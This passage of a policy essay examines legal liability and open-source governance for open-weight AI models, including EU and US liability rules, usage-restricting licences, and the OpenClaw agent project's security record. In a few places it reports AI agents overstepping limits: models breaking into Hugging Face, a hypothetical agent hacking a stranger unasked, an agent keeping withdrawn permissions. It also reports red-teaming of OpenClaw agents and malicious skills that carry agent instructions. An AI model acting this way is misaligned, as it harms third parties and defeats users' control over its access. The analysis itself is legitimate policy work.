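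The directive leaves a gap when no business is involved. If the man had run the compressed model at home, the hobbyists and volunteers would all be exempt, and he could sue only the company that trained the base model under the directive. Member states may set up funds for victims who have nobody to claim from, but they don't have to.

#### Modified models

Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Product-safety rules define what counts as substantial. Where they set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and it must create or increase a hazard. A company that spent $200 removing a model's safeguards and then sold the model could meet this test, even though the modification would use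 far less compute than the threshold in the AI Act guidelines.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that the two laws should use the same test, based on both the compute and the new risks. Otherwise, someone who modifies a model could be a manufacturer under one law but not a provider under the other.

The original developer may still be liable after someone else modifies its model. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control. But under the directive, a manufacturer controls any modification that it "authorises or consents to". An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so a victim could argue that the developer remains liable for every modification. The developer would answer that general permission to modify is not consent to a particular dangerous change. Courts will have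 to settle this, and if they side with victims, many companies will stop publishing weights in Europe.

#### Proof

The man still has to prove his injury, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. A court can order the app's maker to hand over its records, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, was likely, without explaining how the model works.

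The directive covers only injured individuals, so it would not have helped Hugging Face recover its costs after OpenAI's models broke in. It also does not cover discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake could claim only if she had suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, and even then the file's uploader would probably be exempt as a non-commercial supplier.

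The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says several members of the European Parliament have renewed demands for such a law. They worry that the public and European businesses are not fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

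### Opposite proposals in the United States

Some American bills would make developers easier to sue, while others would protect them. The SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious regime. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act with a similar aim, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a federal product-liability claim against both developers and deployers. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office also includes both developer and deployer liability.

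The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead limit developers' liability. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a liability shield in return for openness about training and specifications. The shield covers errors that arise when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product at work. Under the U.S. Congress text, developers could still be sued for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

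The Manhattan Institute proposes a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

These proposals would have very different effects on the man's claim:

| Proposal | Effect on his claim |
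|---|---|
| SAFE AI draft | Probably none, because he was the user and not a third party, and the model answered a question instead of acting by itself |
| AI LEAD Act | He could bring a federal claim against the app's maker, and perhaps against the base model's developer |
| RISE Act | None, because no professional was involved; if his pharmacist had used the model and passed on the bad answer, the developer could be immune |
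| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | None, because it concerns competition between companies and not injuries |

The SAFE AI rule makes more sense for a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where a model acted on its own against an outsider. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so the man could presumably still sue under them.

The RISE Act is less harsh on victims than it sounds. A patient could often still claim against the pharmacist, who usually has insurance and can check an answer before passing it on. But pharmacists can't see a fault in a model's training, so the disclosures that the bill requires would have to be good enough to warn them. An open-weight developer's disclosures might not cover the modified version that the pharmacist was using.

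#### Paying for someone else's fine-tuning

A rule like the one in the SAFE AI draft becomes much more controversial when someone has fine-tuned the model. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Amazon's Ergo into a coding agent, and it breaks into a stranger's computer without being asked. If the law still counts the agent as Amazon's model, Amazon pays for harm caused by a version it never saw. If the law treats the hobbyist as the developer instead, the stranger has a claim against someone who may be anonymous and have only $50,000.

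Californian lawmakers debated this over S.B. 1047. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would make developers liable for harmful modifications and misuse without telling them which safeguards would be enough, and that developers would therefore keep their models closed. Under the bill's final text, someone who modified a model took over responsibility for it only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every hobbyist's version.

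Supporters of liability can answer that the company chose to publish the model, knew that strangers would alter it, and has the money. This argument is persuasive when the danger was already in the weights and a cheap change exposed it, but much less so when the modifier added the danger, for example by training a harmless model on a large collection of attack code. A fair rule could make the original developer pay only in the first case. Courts could look at any worst-case tests the developer ran before release, such as those OpenAI ran for gpt-oss, and treat the absence of such tests as evidence of negligence.

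This would also give the developer something useful to do besides keeping the weights private. In Shavell's terms, the developer would be paying for a risk that its own precautions could reduce.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by senators to make the makers and users of advanced models criminally as well as civilly liable. Prison can deter someone who has no money to lose and so isn't deterred by damages. But criminal law usually requires proof of what a person knew or intended, and it would be harsh on a volunteer who made an honest mistake.

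### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers try to prevent harm through the licence terms of their models. Responsible AI licences, known as RAIL, became popular in 2022 with the image model Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a language model from a large research collaboration. They let people use, change and share a model but forbid a list of uses, and anyone who shares the model must impose the same restrictions. Both models' licences forbid using the model to give medical advice. If the health app's base model had carried such a licence, the firm would have broken it by launching the app.

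Open-source licences in the strict sense can't forbid harmful uses of a model, so a developer has to choose between forbidding those uses and calling the model open source.

#### Who can enforce them

Normally only the person who granted the licence can enforce it, so neither the man in hospital nor a regulator can. The original developer could sue the app's maker, but it would have to pay lawyers over someone else's injury, and it might win very little because it gave the model away.

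A developer that tries to enforce its open licence might not have a strong case. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned free software for model trains, an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open licence can infringe copyright. A copyright claim works against anyone who copies the software, including people who never agreed to the licence. But American copyright requires a human author, and a machine produces a model's weights automatically, so copyright may not cover them. The licence would then be only a contract, which binds people who accepted it, and someone who got the file from a friend could say they never did.

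There seems to be no reported case of a court ruling against anyone for breaking a ban on harmful uses in an AI model's licence. Even a clear breach by a known institution may have no consequences. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, whose terms forbade military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but a Chinese court was unlikely to stop the military from using the tool, and Meta had no way to disable the copy of its model.

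Licence restrictions have had some effect through hosts, which can act on a licence term without proving a breach in court. Hugging Face relied on one when it removed the models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, though it applied the restriction inconsistently.

#### Terms that disappear

Many people who build on a model may never see its restrictions. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. They traced which projects used which models and compared the licences at each step. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the developer dropped the restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence.

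Some of these developers may have meant the permissive licence to cover only their own code, not the model. That might be legally correct, but the next person would still see a page that appeared to allow everything. Putting a new licence on a project does not remove another developer's restrictions, so a company that relied on that page could break the original terms without knowing it.

The researchers also built a program that checks almost 200 kinds of licence clause for conflicts, and found that it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in the applications. A host could therefore catch most of these mistakes, in which licence terms are lost, automatically when someone uploads a project. This would take volunteers very little effort, and it would mainly help people who intend to obey the licence.

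A ban on medical advice might help the man in hospital most as evidence. If the ban had still been on the page when the firm chose its model, he could argue that the firm launched a health app despite a written warning.

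## How open-source projects govern themselves

Open-source projects had ways of controlling their contributors long before lawmakers took an interest in AI. Some of these work even on contributors whose real names are unknown, and a volunteer who can't afford to pay damages may still care about keeping a place in the project.

### Who answers to whom

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, but only its maintainers can add it to the official version. They read the code, test it, question the contributor in public, and accept or refuse the change. The project's history records who wrote each line, so maintainers can trace a fault later. They can also undo a contributor's work or ban the contributor. In 2021 a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel stopped accepting changes from anyone at the University of Minnesota, because researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed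 changes to see whether reviewers would notice. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

Many projects also have a security team that receives reports of flaws in private, and a code of conduct. In November 2024 the Linux kernel's code of conduct committee barred a developer from contributing for one release cycle after he sent a colleague an abusive message. Such codes mostly cover how contributors treat each other and rarely cover what people do with the finished software.

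Maintainers answer to the other maintainers, who can take away their access, and to contributors and users, who can leave. The licence lets anyone copy the code, so people who leave can continue the project separately, which developers call forking. In 2014 several leading contributors to Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, forked it because they disliked how one company controlled it. The two versions merged the next year under an independent foundation. But forking only threatens a maintainer if enough people would follow, and most users of a small project would not know about a dispute.

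A small project may have one tired maintainer and nobody checking that person's work. XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, had this problem. Someone using the name Jia Tan, probably a false one, spent about two years making useful contributions, became a maintainer and in early 2024 added a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because logins on his machine had become half a second slower. Public review narrowly succeeded, and the only penalty was that Jia Tan lost access to the project.

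Bigger projects often have a foundation, which holds the project's name and money and can employ people. It may also have duties as a steward under European law. The foundation's own rules determine whether it can overrule the maintainers.

In Bovens's terms, contributors face a forum that can question them and impose consequences. But the forum consists of people who build or use the software, and someone harmed by the software is usually not part of it.

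### What developers feel responsible for

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people who developed, moderated or used an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The researchers chose this project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other deepfake projects are probably less careful.

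The leaders opposed sexual deepfakes made without consent but thought they could do little to prevent them. They had published the program under the GPL, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. They considered adding a filter to block pornography, or a watermark to label each video as fake, but decided against restrictions because anyone could remove them from the code. One leader also feared that users would move to a fork with no ethical rules or moderators.

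The project's leaders did control whom they helped. Making a convincing deepfake took some skill, and beginners asked for advice on the project's chat server and message board. The leaders refused to help anyone make pornography and banned people who asked. But one leader sometimes saw pornographic uses in crash reports and overlooked them because the reports helped him improve the software.

Another participant thought that a filter would stop many people, since most of those who wanted pornography could not program. This argument seems better than the leaders', because a filter can be useful without stopping everyone. Refusing advice has probably become less effective since the interviews, because image models of real people are now easy to train.

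Pressure from outside had more visible effects. GitHub put the project behind a login page, and Google dropped it from search results. One leader then helped GitHub remove pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page.

Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by how a program works, such as by a hidden fault, and harm caused by how people use it. Openness helps with the first kind because outsiders can find the fault and see who introduced it. It can make the second kind worse because published code saves malicious users a lot of work and the developers cannot see what those users do.

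#### Passing responsibility along

Company engineers share this attitude with volunteers. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI. Seven contributed to open-source projects, four were university researchers, and the others worked for eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals. Most accepted that AI could cause harm but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, usually someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

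One engineer built and published a translation demonstration from existing open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he hadn't built it, and he expected whoever deployed the system to deal with biased translations. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and doesn't know how to stop a buyer from using one to make gun barrels. At a company that built virtual-reality software for military clients, the technical lead was glad that colleagues dealt with the customers and he could ignore some of the social questions.

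When everyone in the health app case reasons like this, the warning about drug combinations disappears even if each person describes their own small part accurately. Widder and Nafus suggest asking people to work with those immediately before and after them in the chain, instead of giving everyone a checklist that assumes they can foresee every use. For the first hobbyist, that would mean telling the next person about the missing warnings, which is much more realistic than predicting a health app.

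#### When developers feel accountable

*The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* (Bartsch, Lother and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 contributors to popular open-source AI software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Five were maintainers. Of the other 21, sixteen contributed only in their free time and five worked on the projects full time for companies such as Alphabet and Meta.

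These developers felt more accountable when many other projects depended on their code, when an employer paid them, or when they hoped future employers would look at their work. Volunteers often rejected the idea that they were accountable. One said that users couldn't get something for free and also demand accountability. The usual licences don't require it either. Of the 70 most popular projects, 56 used one of two licences that exclude liability.

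Developers who felt accountable said they tested their code more carefully, but they were also less willing to contribute. One maintainer said, perhaps with some exaggeration, that if contributors had to answer for everything they published, "nobody would make open source work". The researchers relied on self-reports and did not measure code quality or count how many developers gave up. Still, the answers suggest that heavy personal duties would drive some volunteers away, and that paid staff and developers on widely used projects would accept duties more easily because they already feel accountable.

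New duties also have no effect on people who haven't heard of them. In a 2025 survey by the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux kernel and many other projects, 62% of respondents knew little or nothing about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The figure among maintainers may have been higher, since people uninterested in such rules are unlikely to answer a survey about them. Nearly half of the manufacturers surveyed said they relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes, although the law makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their own products. Awareness has presumably risen since the Act's reporting duties began.

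### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that lets a language model do things for its user, such as reading email, running commands and sending messages. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and more than 80,000 recorded changes, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

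OpenClaw is a program that runs on the user's own machine with whichever AI model the user chooses. A fault in it can be serious, because people give it their passwords and access to their files. In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found a flaw that let a malicious website steal a user's login token and take full control of the program, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

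#### Who fixed the flaws

At first Steinberger released every new version himself. Outsiders did a lot of the early security work. In February the security company AISLE used its own AI system to find 15 of the 73 flaws the project had disclosed by then, and helped fix them. AISLE sells such a system, so it had a commercial reason to help.

Then the reports themselves became a problem. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 of them as genuine and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some people had reported the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it is designed to do that. Other projects had similar trouble. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January because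 so many of the reports were worthless.

OpenClaw's maintainers decided which reports were invalid, using their own written account of how the software should behave. OpenAI similarly judges its own safety tests, but anyone who disagrees with OpenClaw's maintainers can inspect the code and publish the evidence.

The maintainers had a more serious disagreement with *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found major failures. Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off the program's protections and given the agents wide access to the computer. He added that OpenClaw was meant for one trusted person per agent. This was a fair complaint about how people reported the results, but many users also choose convenient settings over safe ones. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the project tightened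 its restrictions.

By spring the project had many more people working on security. Most of the maintainers were volunteers with other jobs, but Tencent had assigned full-time staff, and Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI also helped. The team had added automated tests for each proposed change, and a second person now shared the work of releasing new versions.

AI tools have also made it harder for maintainers to judge whom to trust. Some contributors used them to submit hundreds of changes at once. Others copied changes that someone else had proposed, because the project gave badges for accepted work and a long record made a newcomer look reliable. Maintainers now value screenshots of tests and transcripts of a contributor's conversation with the AI. These are better evidence that the contributor understood the change than a badge is, though a patient attacker like Jia Tan could supply them too.

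#### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, many of them from ClawHub, the project's own site. A skill can contain instructions for the agent as well as code, and it can use any permission the user has given the agent. This makes skills attractive to criminals, who can publish them without approval from the main program's maintainers.

The project arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to help check skills. In one month the team also closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged. The scanner was evidently creating a lot of work for the moderators.

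Malicious OpenClaw skills remained a problem through the year. In June, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported further examples, including two that stole information from Apple computers. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) described a study in which researchers at the security company Acronis found skills that posed as useful tools but stole data, installed hidden remote-access programs or used the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. The number of malicious skills doesn't show how many people installed them.

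TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had been copying harmless skills for AI agents and adding malicious code later. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads. A site that hosts skills would therefore need to check each update as well as the original upload, and preferably warn everyone who had installed an earlier version.

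#### The move to a foundation

On 15 February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would transfer OpenClaw to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). The foundation opened in July as an American non-profit and hired the project's first full-time staff. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, which gave the most. Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026).

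A regulator or an injured user now has an organisation to write to, with employees and some money. It is less clear whom Steinberger answers to. In OpenClaw's announcement, the foundation promised neutrality and good governance but also said that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". It described no way to overrule him. He also leads a team at OpenAI, which sells its own models and agents, so he could face a conflict between his employer's interests and those of OpenClaw's users.

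OpenAI has promised to keep OpenClaw open and independent. If it broke that promise, the other companies that depend on the project could fork the code, and several have the staff to maintain a fork. An ordinary user who wanted safer settings would have much less influence.

The first releases under the foundation had a mixed record. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 added a sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, but left it off by default. The new store for passwords and other secrets did not encrypt them on disk.

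The security company Trail of Bits then audited the program as part of a scheme set up with OpenAI. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. In some cases, an agent doing a long task could keep using a permission after the user had withdrawn it. The maintainers fixed all the flaws that needed action, according to the article, but the fixes protect only users who install them.

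The OpenClaw project became much better at fixing its own problems in under a year, and did so in public. But it had a famous founder and the backing of several of the world's richest technology companies, so a typical volunteer project is unlikely to do as well.

### Proposals to strengthen self-government

#### Money and shared help

Paying maintainers is the most obvious remedy. The interviews by Bartsch and colleagues suggest that paid developers take more care, and a project with two paid maintainers is harder to take over than one with a single exhausted volunteer. But companies tend to pay for the software they use, and they may expect a say in what the maintainers work on.

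Public money can fill some of the gaps. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance and security work on widely used open-source software. A public funder could attach conditions that protect people outside the project, such as a working address for reporting problems, safe default settings and a second person who can approve releases. Volunteers who disliked the conditions could decline the money, so such conditions would probably drive away fewer of them than a legal duty would.

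Projects can also share specialists. In June 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a programme in which engineers use AI to look for flaws in open-source software, check the results before they reach maintainers, and help write fixes. In the first week the engineers proposed 64 changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

Repairing flaws has been slower than finding them. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a running count, lists 2,036 potential flaws in 70 projects. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were waiting for approval. The remaining 1,357, about two-thirds, had no fix yet, though some turned out not to be flaws. More scanning would add to that backlog, so the next donation would be better spent on people who write and review fixes.

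Shared tools can deal with misuse as well as faults. ROOST, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox helped to start in 2025, develops free safety software, including tools for detecting child abuse material. A volunteer who runs a small model archive could not build such tools alone.

#### Foundations that accept duties

A foundation could promise to answer security reports by a deadline, remove malicious add-ons, warn users about serious flaws and publish a record of what it had done. If its contracts with donors included these promises, the donors could stop paying when it broke them. The foundation, rather than individual volunteers, would have these duties, which should reduce the discouraging effect that Bartsch and colleagues found.

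Some foundations would respond by refusing risky projects. Those projects would then have no foundation, although they probably need one more than a harmless library does. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by keeping the duties small and by not making foundations pay for misuse they could not have prevented.

#### A public part in the rules

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that people affected by AI should help govern it. It proposes more flexible and local arrangements than the usual centralised rules, and takes the strong support for open-source AI as a sign that people want power over the technology to be widely shared.

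California lawmakers rewrote the state's age-check law after hearing from Linux developers, who stood to benefit from lighter legal duties.

Open development doesn't by itself give a voice to everyone affected. Of the 64 people in the three interview studies, 62 were men, while nearly all the victims of sexual deepfakes are women. Public participation in rule-making would add most if it included people who never write code, such as a woman whose face was used in a deepfake or a patient who relied on a health app. A foundation could start by giving such people seats on the body that decides default settings and hears complaints, with the power to make maintainers reply.

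### Why these controls don't bind people who leave

Projects can deal fairly well with accidental faults, careless contributors and malicious code in their official releases. With enough moderators, they can also limit harmful add-ons on their own sites. In each case, the person responsible wants something the project controls, such as access, approval, help or an audience.

Someone who downloads the code and leaves needs none of these. The licence already allows the copy, and a ban from the chat server does not affect it. The criminals who built WormGPT on EleutherAI's model had no reason to care what its developers thought of them. Users can also undo maintainers' cautious settings. Pogorelec describes an operator who connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and configured several of the tools to run without approval.

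People who leave a project like OpenClaw to run their own version have to copy its later fixes or stay exposed to flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers confirmed more than 500 flaws in under four months, so most people have a good reason to stay close to the official version and accept its rules.

Model weights need much less upkeep than software. An image model that someone fine-tuned to make fake nude images of a classmate will work just as well next year without any updates. Reviewers also can't read weights line by line as they can code, so they may miss a harmful change even if someone submits it for review. The controls that open-source software projects have developed over decades are therefore weaker for weights, which are also harder to recall.
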